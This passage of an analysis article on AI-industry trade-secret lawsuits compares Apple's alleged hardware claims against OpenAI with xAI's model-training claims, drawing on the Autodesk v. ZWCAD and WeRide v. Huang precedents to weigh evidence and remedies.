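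The number of lawsuits doesn't show how much theft there is. A company may sue partly to frighten employees who are thinking of leaving, as the defendants in several of these cases claim, and another may settle a dispute over a real theft to avoid publicity. xAI and X, which have the same owner, also account for three of the five other cases in the table.

### Why hardware secrets are different

Apple's case is about devices and how to make them. Lowenstein Sandler notes that it doesn't center on the models and software usually associated with AI. That could make it easier for Apple to prove that OpenAI used its secrets.

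If xAI suspected that OpenAI had copied a training method, it couldn't check by using ChatGPT. Even OpenAI might struggle to tell which idea gave a model a particular ability. But Apple can buy OpenAI's speaker when it goes on sale, take it apart, and compare the circuit board and metal finish with its own. Factories and component makers will also have orders, drawings and process records, so Apple won't have to depend entirely on OpenAI's records.

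In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), Davila let Autodesk's claim go ahead because a competitor's program allegedly had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's, which suggested copying. Apple could make the same argument if a circuit board in OpenAI's speaker repeated an unusual mistake from one of Apple's schematics.

In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), Davila granted an injunction to a self-driving car company whose former hardware chief had joined a startup called AllRide. WeRide's expert said AllRide couldn't have independently developed the driving abilities it showed ten weeks after the hardware chief left. AllRide also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide did, where WeRide's code would work. A year later, Davila ruled against AllRide without a trial because it had destroyed evidence, partly by moving staff to an app with disappearing messages. That ruling makes Liu's alleged instructions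 to Peng more dangerous for the defendants if Apple can show that evidence is missing.

The speed of OpenAI's product development is unlikely to help Apple's case as much as the defendants' speed helped WeRide's. Tan and his colleagues will have had more than two years by the time OpenAI's first device ships, and experienced designers could plausibly build a speaker in that time without stolen files.

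Taking the speaker apart would not show whether OpenAI had used Apple's component costs, and a better test method might leave no trace on a circuit board that passed. For those secrets, Apple would need OpenAI's internal records, just as xAI would have. xAI's claims also extended beyond software to the cabling and cooling of its data centers.

The remedies could also differ. OpenAI could replace a disputed part of a device, but a company that trained a model with a stolen method might have to retrain it. A judge would also have trouble deciding which of the company's later models had benefited from the method.
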